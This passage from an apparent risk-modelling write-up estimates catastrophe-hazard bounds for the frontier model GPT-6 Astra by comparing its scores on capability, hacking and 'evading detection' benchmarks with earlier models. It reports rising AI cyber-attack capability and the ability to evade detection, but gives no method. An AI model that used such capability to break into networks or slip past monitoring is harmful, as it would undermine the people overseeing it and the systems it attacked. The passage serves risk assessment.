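A modeller who can't decide between measures can report the zero-failure bound under each. If the hazard depends on one of them and never falls as that measure rises, the largest bound is safe to use, because it is at least as high as the bound from the right measure, whichever that is. This approach can be too cautious, because a new system that sets a record on even one irrelevant measure gets no bound at all. With 20 measures, that would happen to about half of all ordinary systems. Each measure included therefore needs a plausible link to the harm.

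### Was GPT-6 Astra inside the range?

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. Companies seldom publish system-years, so suppose that before then Grok 4 had run for 1,000 system-years, GPT-5.6 Sol for 600 and Claude Fable 5 for 300, all without a catastrophe. The last column shows how much of this record a modeller could apply to Astra without assuming a slope.

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Highest known earlier value | Inside the range? | System-years credited |
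|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Missing | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | Unknown | 1,000 or none |
| ECI | 169 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | No | None |
| Time horizon | About a working week (second-hand, new suite) | At least 16 hours (Mythos Preview, old suite) | Unknown | Unknown |
| The Last Ones | Missing | Nearly complete (GPT-5.6 Sol, Mythos 5) | Unknown | About 600, because of the ceiling |
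| Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | No | None |
| CyScenarioBench | 59% | 27% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | No | None |
| Evading detection | 52% | 51% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Nearly | About 600 |

A modeller who relied on compute would credit Astra with 1,000 years and report a bound of 0.003 a year if Astra used no more training compute than Grok 4, but would have no bound if it used more. The time horizon doesn't settle the matter either, because the two values come from different suites and Mythos Preview's is only a minimum.

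Astra scores 6.5 points above the earlier record on ECI. Claude Fable 5's 300 years give a bound of 0.01 on the hazard. If the hazard doubles every five points, the bound for Astra is about 0.025.

The hacking tests disagree mainly because they differ in difficulty. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 nearly completed The Last Ones, so even a perfect result there would put Astra only slightly above them. On Zero Energy, Astra succeeded in all eleven completed runs, which implies a true success rate of at least 76 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Mathur notes that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut a twelfth run short.

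Astra also formed hypotheses about the protected services there, designed experiments to test them and built its own tools. AISI had not seen such behaviour in any of its earlier ranges, according to Help Net Security. But Sol is the only model from before September with a reported Zero Energy result, so the table can't show whether Mythos 5 would have matched Astra.

Irregular made both CyScenarioBench, in which models carry out whole attacks, and FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware. Astra's success rate on FrontierCyber was 63 percent on Easy challenges, 30 percent on Medium and 39 percent on Hard, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for Sol. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. The labels are a poor guide to difficulty, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones.

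The choice of difficulty level also changes the estimated hazard. Sol's 600 years give a bound of 0.005. If the hazard triples with each unit of log-odds, the bound for Astra is about 0.013 based on the Medium challenges, 0.022 based on CyScenarioBench and 0.066 based on the Easy challenges.

Astra was outside the known range on general capability and on breaking into networks, but close to Sol on evading detection. Sol's record therefore supports a bound of about 0.005 a year for a harm limited by the need to stay hidden. If the harm instead depends on breaking into a well-protected network, Astra would need 600 system-years of its own without a catastrophe to support the same bound.
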